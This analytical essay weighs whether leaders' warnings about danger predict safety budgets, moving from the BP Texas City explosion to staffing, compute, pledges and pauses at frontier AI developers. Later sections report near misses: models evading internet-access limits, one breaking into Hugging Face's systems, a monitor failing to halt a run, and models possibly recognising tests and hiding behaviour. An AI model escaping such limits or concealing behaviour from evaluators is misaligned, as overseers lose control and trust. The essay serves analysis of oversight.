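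Inquiries also lack a comparison group. Suppose 40 of 100 refineries make deep cuts and have bad audits, which doubles their yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 2%. We would expect 0.8 explosions a year among those 40 and 0.6 among the other 60. Investigators would find cuts and bad audits before 57% of explosions (0.8 / 1.4), and each of those reports would make the disaster look almost inevitable. Yet 98% of the refineries with cuts and bad audits would have no explosion in a given year.

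The Texas City evidence is less vulnerable to hindsight than most because much of it, including the 2002 study, the consultants' survey and the 2005 business plan, described the danger before the explosion. Hindsight could still have influenced which of more than 30,000 documents the investigators chose to quote. The Baker panel said its judgement about Browne was made in hindsight, so it is much weaker evidence than the budget figures.

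### Earnings pressure and injuries

Archival studies cover ordinary years at many firms, so they avoid choosing cases by their outcome. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied what happens when managers are under pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Missing a forecast can be expensive. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they note that eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed by one cent.

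Caskey and Ozel compared firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Firms that meet or just beat a forecast are more likely to have made a special effort to do so. According to OHS Insider, about one in 24 workers was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, in data for 2002 to 2011. With controls for other differences, injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast. The sample was 35,350 yearly observations of workplaces belonging to 868 firms. Higher injury rates went with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice.

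The study does not prove that the forecasts caused the injuries. A rush of orders, for example, could both lift profits just above the forecast and tire the staff. But managers' beliefs about danger are unlikely to change whenever profits come close to a forecast, so those beliefs do not easily explain the pattern. A forecaster who knows that Ruiz worries about her tanks would still want to know how close she is to missing this quarter's target.

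Attention from analysts can also improve safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed. In an early version, they reported that these firms invested more in safety and more often included safety clauses in their CEOs' pay contracts. Both results may be right, since analysts who ask about accidents could improve safety on average even if safety is at risk when a firm only narrowly meets a forecast. But both studies measured injuries, so they provide little evidence about explosions.

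### Commitment that costs something

Nobody has run a trial comparing sincere commitment with commitment that is only declared. The inquiries suggest some ways to tell them apart, starting with how a company treats safety spending when it wants to save money. One of BP's refinery heads considered the 1999 cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, which is better evidence of that manager's priorities than a speech would be. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that regulators require a safety review before companies cut budgets, reorganise or merge. *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (AIHA, 2025) reports that the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the investigation by April 2025.

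The size of a maintenance budget can be misleading because it includes repairs as well as prevention. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. If one of Olsen's tanks ruptured and he spent $10 million on repairs, his maintenance budget might exceed Ruiz's. An outsider needs to know how much of the budget is for prevention and whether anyone can cut that money halfway through the year.

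Until 2003, the bonus formula at BP's Texas City refinery included how promptly staff completed the repairs and other actions that process safety reviews had called for. The completion rate was 95% in 2002. BP then dropped this measure from the formula, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the change in the formula, though the budget cuts may also have contributed.

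Authority to stop work is a more direct test, because a stoppage costs money immediately, while nobody sees the accident it prevents. Employees at Texas City told the consultants about dangerous conditions that persisted because a unit could not "come down now". On the day of the explosion, the unit started up although managers knew several of its instruments were faulty. A written right to stop work would have meant little there unless employees had used it without losing standing. Ruiz's inspectors would be stronger evidence of her commitment if they had closed a profitable tank in a busy month and she had backed them.

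Reporting lines affect whether the people with authority hear about danger in time. Reports to BP's board did not mention the three major accidents of 2004. After the crashes, Boeing had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each aircraft programme. That helped, but in 2024 an expert panel for the US aviation regulator found that employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf could still face retaliation, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

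## Leaders' beliefs and safety resources at AI developers

Safety allocation is the share of a frontier AI developer's staff, computing power or budget that goes to reducing the risks of its models. These shares can differ widely at the same company, so a forecaster has to decide which one to predict. An outsider who wants to compare an AI leader's warnings with the company's spending usually has only a rough count of safety staff and a few remarks about computing power, whereas the Texas City investigators could read the refinery's budgets.

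### Counting people, chips and money

Headcount is the easiest of the three to estimate, but the estimate depends on who counts as safety staff. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live report of the trial on thevergetoday.pages.dev, he included the people who build guardrails and test models, the preparedness and alignment teams, the team that writes rules for model behavior, and several groups of investigators. Someone interested only in catastrophes might exclude some of these people, while a count of full-time safety teams misses a researcher who spends one day a week on safety. Identifying safety staff became harder in July 2026, when OpenAI's head of safety left and the company merged safety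 and research under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

The share of staff who work on safety also depends on how many other people the company employs. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A company with 1,000 employees might have 400 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. If it hires 1,000 salespeople, those 100 fall from 10% to 5% of its staff but remain a quarter of its researchers.

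Safety researchers need enough chips to run large experiments, but computing power is hard to classify. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a training run uses 100 units of computing and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes a sixth of the total for that run. We can't work out the share for the whole company from this figure, because OpenAI also uses chips to serve customers. Monitoring also differs from research on how to make models safer, and a company could do a lot of one and little of the other. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* gives better figures for total computing at some of the largest developers, but it combines research, training and products without separating out safety.

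Safety's share of a developer's budget would count both staff and chips by their cost. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic's total costs in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for computing to train models and $2.7 billion for computing to run them for customers. A hypothetical $100 million spent on safety that year would have been about 1% of total costs, or 2.4% of spending on training. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, even a safety budget that doubled every year would halve as a share of computing and infrastructure spending each year.

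Some people have used publications as a substitute for all three. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, mostly from recent years. It warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because a list of papers is not the same as the posts a company puts on its front page. A company could also raise the safety share of its publications just by publishing less of everything else. Developers have commercial reasons to keep their best methods for building stronger models secret, while safety research improves their reputation.

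### What the five companies' leaders say and what is known about their spending

The widest headcount comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026). Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Her method isn't public. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

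The table sets these figures beside some of the leaders' public statements about catastrophic risk.

| Company and leader | Statements about the danger | Safety staff | Share of computing power or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | Signed a statement on the risk of extinction (May 2023); said unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" (August 2026) | About 200 (May 2026) | No company-wide figure; monitoring adds about 20% to computing (August 2026) |
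| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Signed the same statement (May 2023); called the arrival of powerful AI a test of the species (January 2026) | About 170 together with Google DeepMind (March 2026) | No reliable public figure |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | Signed the same statement (May 2023) | See Anthropic | No reliable public figure |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns (July 2025) | No reliable public figure | No reliable public figure |
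| xAI, Elon Musk | Testified to having warned President Obama about AI in 2015 (April 2026) | Two or three (March 2026) | No reliable public figure |

The available figures for Meta's safety staff are not very reliable. The EA Crux Project, a machine-written reference site, lists 20 to 40 people. It also lists 50 to 100 safety staff at Anthropic, about 20% of the company, which would imply a total staff of no more than about 500. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's total staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026.

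The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, so their signatures cannot be used to predict differences between their companies, however sincere each of them was.

The mismatch between a leader's stated beliefs and his company's safety resources is clearest in Musk's case. He testified that he had talked to "anyone and everyone" about AI safety, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports, and that safety requires AI builders to be free from the need to make money for investors. Yet xAI has the smallest reported safety team of the four companies in Olson's count. Musk also admitted not knowing what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the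 stand at OpenAI trial*. In Hambrick and Mason's terms, he may believe in the danger without attending to what his own firm does about it. But Musk was suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit, so he had good reason to present himself in court as a defender of safety. Olson's count may also miss xAI engineers who do safety work as part of another job.

Amodei's statements vary with the audience. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". In the prospectus for investors that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, the company warned that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says that the same document mentions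 existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, because lawyers include every serious risk so that investors cannot complain later, and a company selling shares also wants to sound like a normal business.

Anthropic's safety research also has a commercial explanation, which Fortune, in a profile of Amodei, summarized as "safety leads to sales". Companies that buy AI models want them to follow instructions and want to understand why they give certain answers. Anthropic might therefore pay for research on both problems even if nobody there expected a catastrophe. A forecaster who attributed all of that spending to Amodei's beliefs would overestimate what an equally worried leader would spend in a business where safety didn't increase sales.

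### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It made an unusually precise pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after it started. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left for Anthropic and complained that OpenAI had neglected safety and given computing power and other resources to its product teams. OpenAI started a successor team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024, then broke it up in February 2026 and moved its six members into research and product teams. Kolter told the court that other teams had taken over some of the superalignment team's research. But a forecaster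 who took the 20% at face value in 2023 would have expected the team to keep a large claim on the company's chips until 2027.

Even if OpenAI had fully honoured its pledge, the promised computing power would have become a small share of its total. The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded anything it secured later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year. If its capacity had grown at that rate since the pledge, the promised amount would have equalled 20% / 3³, or about 0.7%, of its capacity three years later. This figure is rough because the growth rate is recent and chips get cheaper, but it shows why forecasters need to check which total a promised percentage refers to.

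### Pauses made and pauses dropped

Several decisions in 2026 are better evidence than essays or testimony because they required the companies to give something up, or would have. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development unilaterally if its models became more capable than it could safely control. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Amodei had published the essay about humanity's rite of passage only a month earlier, so a loss of concern seems an unlikely explanation.

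A leader can fear a danger and still see no point in stopping alone. Suppose five similar developers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, and one of them pauses. If its rivals take over its customers and researchers and carry on at the same total pace, the chance stays at 10%. A leader who put the original risk at 50% would likewise expect the pause to leave it at 50%. A leader's decision can therefore depend more on how effective they think a precaution will be than on how large they think the danger is. A pause could lower the risk if it persuaded rivals to stop or governments to act. The argument against pausing alone is also convenient for a company that would lose money by pausing, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it reflects a judgement about risk or about revenue.

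OpenAI paused twice. On August 18 it announced that it had halted some training for two weeks. It also introduced monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they must stop the run immediately, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman told the journalist Alex Heath the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic did not pause, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that would make a pause necessary.

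Anthropic's reasoning resembles Olsen's confidence in his inspectors. Amodei can worry a lot about AI and still keep developing it if he trusts the safeguards, so an outsider would need evidence about the safeguards themselves.

The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to document a training run's safety before continuing it. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November it had introduced them, along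 with a required review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

None of the three measures of safety allocation captures a pause well. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, or 7% of a year, but the first covered only some of the company's training. Chips left idle by a pause are not doing safety work, and a pause does not change the size of a safety team. Yet the delay may have cost more than a year of some teams' salaries, which a forecaster who looked only at headcount would have missed.

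Both of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, which suggests that they depended more on new evidence than on Altman's general outlook. He had signed the statement about extinction three years earlier without stopping training. This timing fits the idea that specific beliefs about a company's own models predict its conduct better than general beliefs about AI. However, the pauses may also have been a response to pressure, since the incidents gave customers, staff and governments reasons to demand action. A CEO with no private worries might have paused too.

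OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind its rivals as well. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks* describes a company post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers should have to show their safeguards work before exceeding agreed limits. They argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position, that most measures to slow development depend on the whole industry. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. 苗 describes a University of Chicago study that goes further. In its model of a race, companies inevitably put resources into speed before safety. On that view, leaders' beliefs would make little difference unless they led to an agreement.

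The events of 2026 do not support a conclusion that strong, because OpenAI paused without an agreement. They show that leaders who warn more in public do not always hold back more, though there may still be a moderate tendency for them to do so. Five companies are too few to detect such a tendency, because a correlation between leaders' concern and safety allocation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the CEO effect on CSR would allow at most about 0.55. The press also reports pauses and resignations far more readily than ordinary budget meetings, where a leader's beliefs may have a steadier influence that outsiders don't see.

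### Pressure from staff

Employees who build the models can also influence how much a company does about safety. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the best researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given those researchers great leverage over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep these researchers. This fits the earlier finding that employees' politics predicted CSR better at firms that rely on skilled staff.

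Campaign donations give a partial record of how much staff and executives agree. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, supported states' right to pass AI safety laws, and Brockman opposed his candidacy in the June 2026 primary. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's top-donating employees nevertheless gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. At Anthropic, workers and executives supported the same side.

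A few wealthy donors can account for most of such a sum, so it may not represent the views of OpenAI's staff as a whole. At Anthropic, the agreement could arise because executives persuade staff, because staff persuade executives, or because people who share Amodei's views apply to work there. The third seems likely to explain at least part of the agreement, since Anthropic has been known for its warnings for years. The OpenAI split is still useful to a forecaster because it shows that Brockman's political spending was a poor guide to what some of the company's most valuable employees wanted.

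Those employees seem to have had some effect. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions depended mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology. Executives have also had to respond to public opinion, so it's hard to say how much of the change staff caused. These are all political decisions, and supporting an auditing bill does not put more people or chips into safety work.

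OpenAI limits how much disagreement it will accept. In the autumn it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to Curi, the company said the employees had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

Colleagues who agree about a candidate may still disagree about safety at their company. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. The next day the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him and put the risk above 10% within the decade, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had been giving similar warnings.

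## How far the findings carry over to AI developers

Researchers have mostly studied large, established companies run by hired chief executives. Alphabet and Meta probably appear in some of the American samples, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private or did not yet exist when researchers collected most of the data. Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg have led their companies from the start, but the estimate that CEOs account for about 30% of the variation in CSR scores leaves out founding CEOs. A forecaster who applies it to AI developers assumes that founders affect budgets about as much as hired CEOs do, and that safety work resembles the conduct that CSR ratings measure.

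### Who controls the developers

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers got little control. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each ordinary Class A share carries one vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If the founders agree, they can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

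However, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and can remove them. Its trustees should have no financial interest in the company. The directors it elects could in principle replace Amodei. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If he is right, Amodei's beliefs may become a worse guide to Anthropic's budget as his co-founders leave.

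Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This obligation gives Amodei a legal justification for unprofitable safety work but doesn't require any particular amount of it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the obligation could lead some investors to discount the stock. If the shares sold for 10% less, Anthropic would have to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same sum.

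Analysts also forecast listed companies' profits, and Caskey and Ozel found higher injury rates at firms that only just met those forecasts. The founders' votes protect them from hostile shareholders but not from a falling share price, which would reduce the value of their employees' stock. So we can't infer from the larger CEO effect at private Swedish firms whether Amodei's influence will shrink now that Anthropic is listed.

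OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, when its nonprofit parent was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and took a 26% stake, according to the blog New Savanna (2026). The foundation appoints the company's directors, so Altman, the chief executive, could lose his job without a vote by the other shareholders. An earlier board dismissed him in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. His position evidently depends on his staff as well as on the foundation, so staff can also make demands of him.

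Hassabis runs DeepMind, which has been part of Google since 2014. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind had tried for years to negotiate more independence and failed. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has authority over DeepMind's total budget, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes. Hassabis's beliefs may therefore be more useful for predicting how DeepMind divides up its researchers, and Pichai's for predicting how many chips it gets.

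Zuckerberg and Musk have the most formal power. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes and chairs its board. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and he has long controlled most of SpaceX's votes. The largest known mismatch between a leader's warnings and his company's safety resources is at xAI, although we would expect the closest matches at these two companies if freedom to act were enough to make leaders spend according to their beliefs. One case cannot refute the theory, but a forecaster should not treat voting control as a sign that a leader will act on his fears.

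Governments can limit even a leader with secure control of a company. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, one of its most capable models. Officials seemed to fear misuse of the model's hacking abilities, and also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The request concerned access to a model, not Anthropic's safety budget, but it removed a choice that would otherwise have been Amodei's.

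### Racing for models, money and staff

On Hambrick and Abrahamson's scale of managerial discretion, AI developers would score high for growth and research spending, but their capital intensity would lower the score. The computer industry scored near the top in 1995, when computer makers did not sign contracts on today's scale. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The cash and the proceeds together cover 31% of the commitments. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders or new investors, regardless of what Amodei believes about AI.

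These contracts set how much computing Anthropic pays for. In principle it could use any of it for safety experiments, but it has to earn enough to pay the bills. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power that cost $1 billion each, and each unit serving customers earns $1.25 billion. It must use 80 units for customers to break even, which leaves 20 for safety and for training new models. Raising safety from 5 units to 10 would cut training from 15 to 10. Cutting training by a third could make next year's model worse, which could then lose the developer customers.

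Some of Anthropic's owners are also its suppliers. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the time of the listing and Broadcom about $1 billion. According to the prospectus, the holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. Suppliers can influence the company even without votes, because Broadcom provides computing equipment and offers to help finance it, and Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more under certain conditions. Google also competes directly with Anthropic through DeepMind.

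Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A chief executive who accepts this will see slowing down as a threat to the company's survival, and may not feel free to slow down even with complete control of the board. Safety staff notice the pressure too. Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Safety teams also compete with colleagues at their own company for chips, as Jan Leike complained when he left OpenAI.

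But competition still leaves developers some choice. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called Astra in the week ending October 3, 2026, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the plan. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that the three companies also plan to set up, by early 2027, a safety standards body without government oversight.

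An agreement of this kind could make leaders' beliefs more important but less useful for comparing companies. If three worried chief executives agreed that each company would spend at least 10% of its computing power on safety, their beliefs would have raised all three budgets. But the budgets would be more alike, so a researcher who partitioned the variation in spending would find a smaller CEO effect than before.

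### Beliefs outside the usual range

Past samples included CEOs who disagreed about politics or the climate, but probably very few who thought their own main product might kill everyone. An estimate from one range of beliefs may not hold in another, just as Bernile and colleagues found that moderate and severe childhood disasters had opposite effects.

AI leaders' beliefs may also be too similar to predict much. A correlation of 0.55 between worry and budgets in a wider group of leaders would fall to about 0.31 among AI leaders if worry had the same effect on their budgets but varied only half as much. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which suggests their views are fairly similar. The range may be wider if Zuckerberg and Musk are included.

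Fear of AI can also be a reason to build it quickly. Suppose a leader thinks the first company to build a very powerful system will determine how safe that system is. Using more chips for safety work would make the leader's own system less dangerous but reduce the chance of finishing first.

| | 10% of chips for safety | 30% of chips for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing first | 50% | 30% |
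| Risk of catastrophe if this company is first | 15% | 8% |
| Total risk if a rival's system would carry a 30% risk | 22.5% | 23.4% |
| Total risk if a rival's system would carry a 15% risk | 15.0% | 12.9% |

A leader who thinks rivals are careless and puts their risk at 30% will choose the smaller safety budget (0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%). A leader who thinks rivals are more careful and puts their risk at 15% will choose the larger one. Doubling every risk in the table would not change either decision, so in this example a forecaster would learn more from asking what the leader thinks of rivals than from asking how dangerous AI is.

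The same person can feel both pressures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that society will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, but also that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Neither statement would help an outsider predict how he would allocate additional chips.

Beliefs may also predict spending better at AI developers than in earlier research. A CEO's party donations are only loosely connected with pollution or charity, whereas an AI leader's views on AI bear directly on the safety budget. Several AI leaders have also explained their views at length over many years, which gives outsiders far more evidence than two or three donations to a candidate.

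### Safety work that sells

Most CSR spending does little for the product, but some safety work makes an AI model easier to sell. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from its GPT-3 model, which was more than 100 times as large.

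Commercial benefits of this kind weaken the link between beliefs and budgets. Suppose a company has $80 million of safety projects that would each pay for themselves, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak data. Any sensible leader would fund them. Another $20 million would go to work that customers never see, such as testing whether an unreleased model would deceive its developers. If only a worried leader would fund that work, the safety budget is $100 million under that leader and $80 million under an unworried one. The totals differ modestly, even though the two leaders made opposite decisions about the unprofitable work. An outsider trying to infer a leader's beliefs should look at that spending separately, if the company reveals it.

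The contrast with CSR is one of degree, since CSR can also improve a company's reputation. Safety research resembles ordinary research and development, so studies of research budgets may be a better guide than studies of CSR ratings. However, the results from executives who switched firms conflict with those from CEOs who died suddenly on how much research budgets depend on the leader.

### Growing teams and shrinking shares

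CSR ratings mostly measure whether a company has a programme, while a safety allocation is a share of the company's resources. In a fast-growing company, the two can give opposite impressions. If a developer grows from 500 employees to 5,000 while its safety team grows from 100 to 300, the team triples but its share of the staff falls from 20% to 6%.

The chief executive could point to the team's growth and a critic to the fall in its share, and both would be right. If the team's main job is to test four new models a year, 300 people can do it more thoroughly than 100. But if the other employees all create work for the safety team, it is more stretched than before, because each member now has nearly 16 colleagues to keep up with instead of four.

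Suppose an AI developer grows from 500 to 5,000 employees while its safety team grows from 100 to 300, so the team's share of staff falls from 20% to 6%. The chief executive may be as worried about safety as before. Keeping the share at 20% would have meant hiring 900 safety specialists instead of 200, and there may not have been 900 good candidates. A fairer test would compare the company with a rival that also grew from 500 to 5,000 employees, but under a less worried leader. If the rival's safety team grew from 50 to 100, its share fell from 10% to 2%. Both shares fell sharply, but the more worried leader's company still has three times its rival's share. Comparing companies of similar size is therefore a better way to judge how worried their leaders are than following one company as it grows.

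### A hazard without a long accident record

Engineers can give Ruiz and Olsen a yearly rupture risk of 1 in 200 only if they have watched many similar tanks. About 600 tank-years without a rupture would show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is no higher than that, because 0.995^600 is about 5%. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Six developers working for four years without one would provide only 24 developer-years. Even if each developer faced a 12% chance of catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none occurred in that time (0.88^24). The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the developers keep building more powerful models.

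Aviation and nuclear power have much longer records, including accidents that investigators have studied in detail. David Robinson wants AI developers to learn from both industries. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, but that the inevitable failures become more serious as the technology improves, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

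A company can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors. According to the fullest account of the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Robinson believes that a failure with a very powerful system might allow no second attempt, so developers have to get it nearly right the first time. He also wrote that he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control.

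Robinson wants layers of safeguards so that a single human error "does not open a door to disaster", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. If three safeguards fail independently, each one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. But if one mistake can disable all three, the third safeguard adds much less protection. 凤凰网 mentions a mistake of this type at Anthropic, which admitted that a configuration error had switched off some of its protection.

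Nuclear engineers can design such layers because they know a lot about how reactors fail, but AI researchers know much less about how a very capable model would fail. Robinson seems to accept this, since he also calls for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, and warns that models may recognise tests and hide their behaviour. AI developers should therefore find it easier to borrow the nuclear industry's careful planning and authority to stop work than its calculations of failure rates. According to Constantin, OpenAI responded to the essay by saying that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

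Developers have a short record of near misses. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it was designed to. A count of such events might serve the same purpose as the count of leaks and spills at Texas City, but it would be hard to interpret because better monitoring would uncover more incidents and make a careful developer look worse.

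According to upper echelons theory, leaders rely more on their own experience and values when the facts are unclear. AI developers lack a long accident record, so their leaders' outlooks should influence budgets more than they would in an industry with good accident statistics. But a belief that rests on little evidence can also change quickly. A leader who put the yearly chance of a serious escape at 1% might raise it to 20% after one near miss, and a forecast based on last year's interviews would be out of date.

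### What a correlation is worth to a forecaster

Even if every condition favoured the forecaster, a leader's beliefs would reveal only part of what the company will do. If the 30% CEO effect on CSR carried over to safety allocation and consisted entirely of beliefs, the correlation r between beliefs and safety allocation would be about 0.55. Assume that beliefs and allocations follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Two formulas then give the practical value of the correlation:

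reduction in forecast error = 1 − √(1 − r²)

chance of picking the firm with the larger safety allocation = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Forecast error here means the standard deviation of the gap between the forecast and the true figure, and the arcsine is in radians. The second formula applies to a forecaster who sees two firms and picks the one with the more worried leader.

| Assumption | Correlation | Reduction in forecast error | Right choice between two firms |
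|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs make up the whole 30% | 0.55 | 16% | 68% |
| The same, but 40% of the variation in measured beliefs is noise | 0.42 | 9% | 64% |
| Beliefs make up a quarter of the 30% | 0.27 | 4% | 59% |
| Weak link | 0.10 | 0.5% | 53% |

Suppose the average safety allocation is 6% and the standard deviation is 3 percentage points. A forecaster who guesses 6% for every developer has a typical error of 3 points. If the correlation between leaders' beliefs and allocations is 0.55, knowing those beliefs reduces the error to 2.5 points. If it is 0.10, the error falls only to 2.98 points. Six developers make 15 pairs. The forecaster would expect to identify the developer with the larger allocation in about ten pairs at the higher correlation and eight at the lower, compared with seven or eight by tossing a coin.

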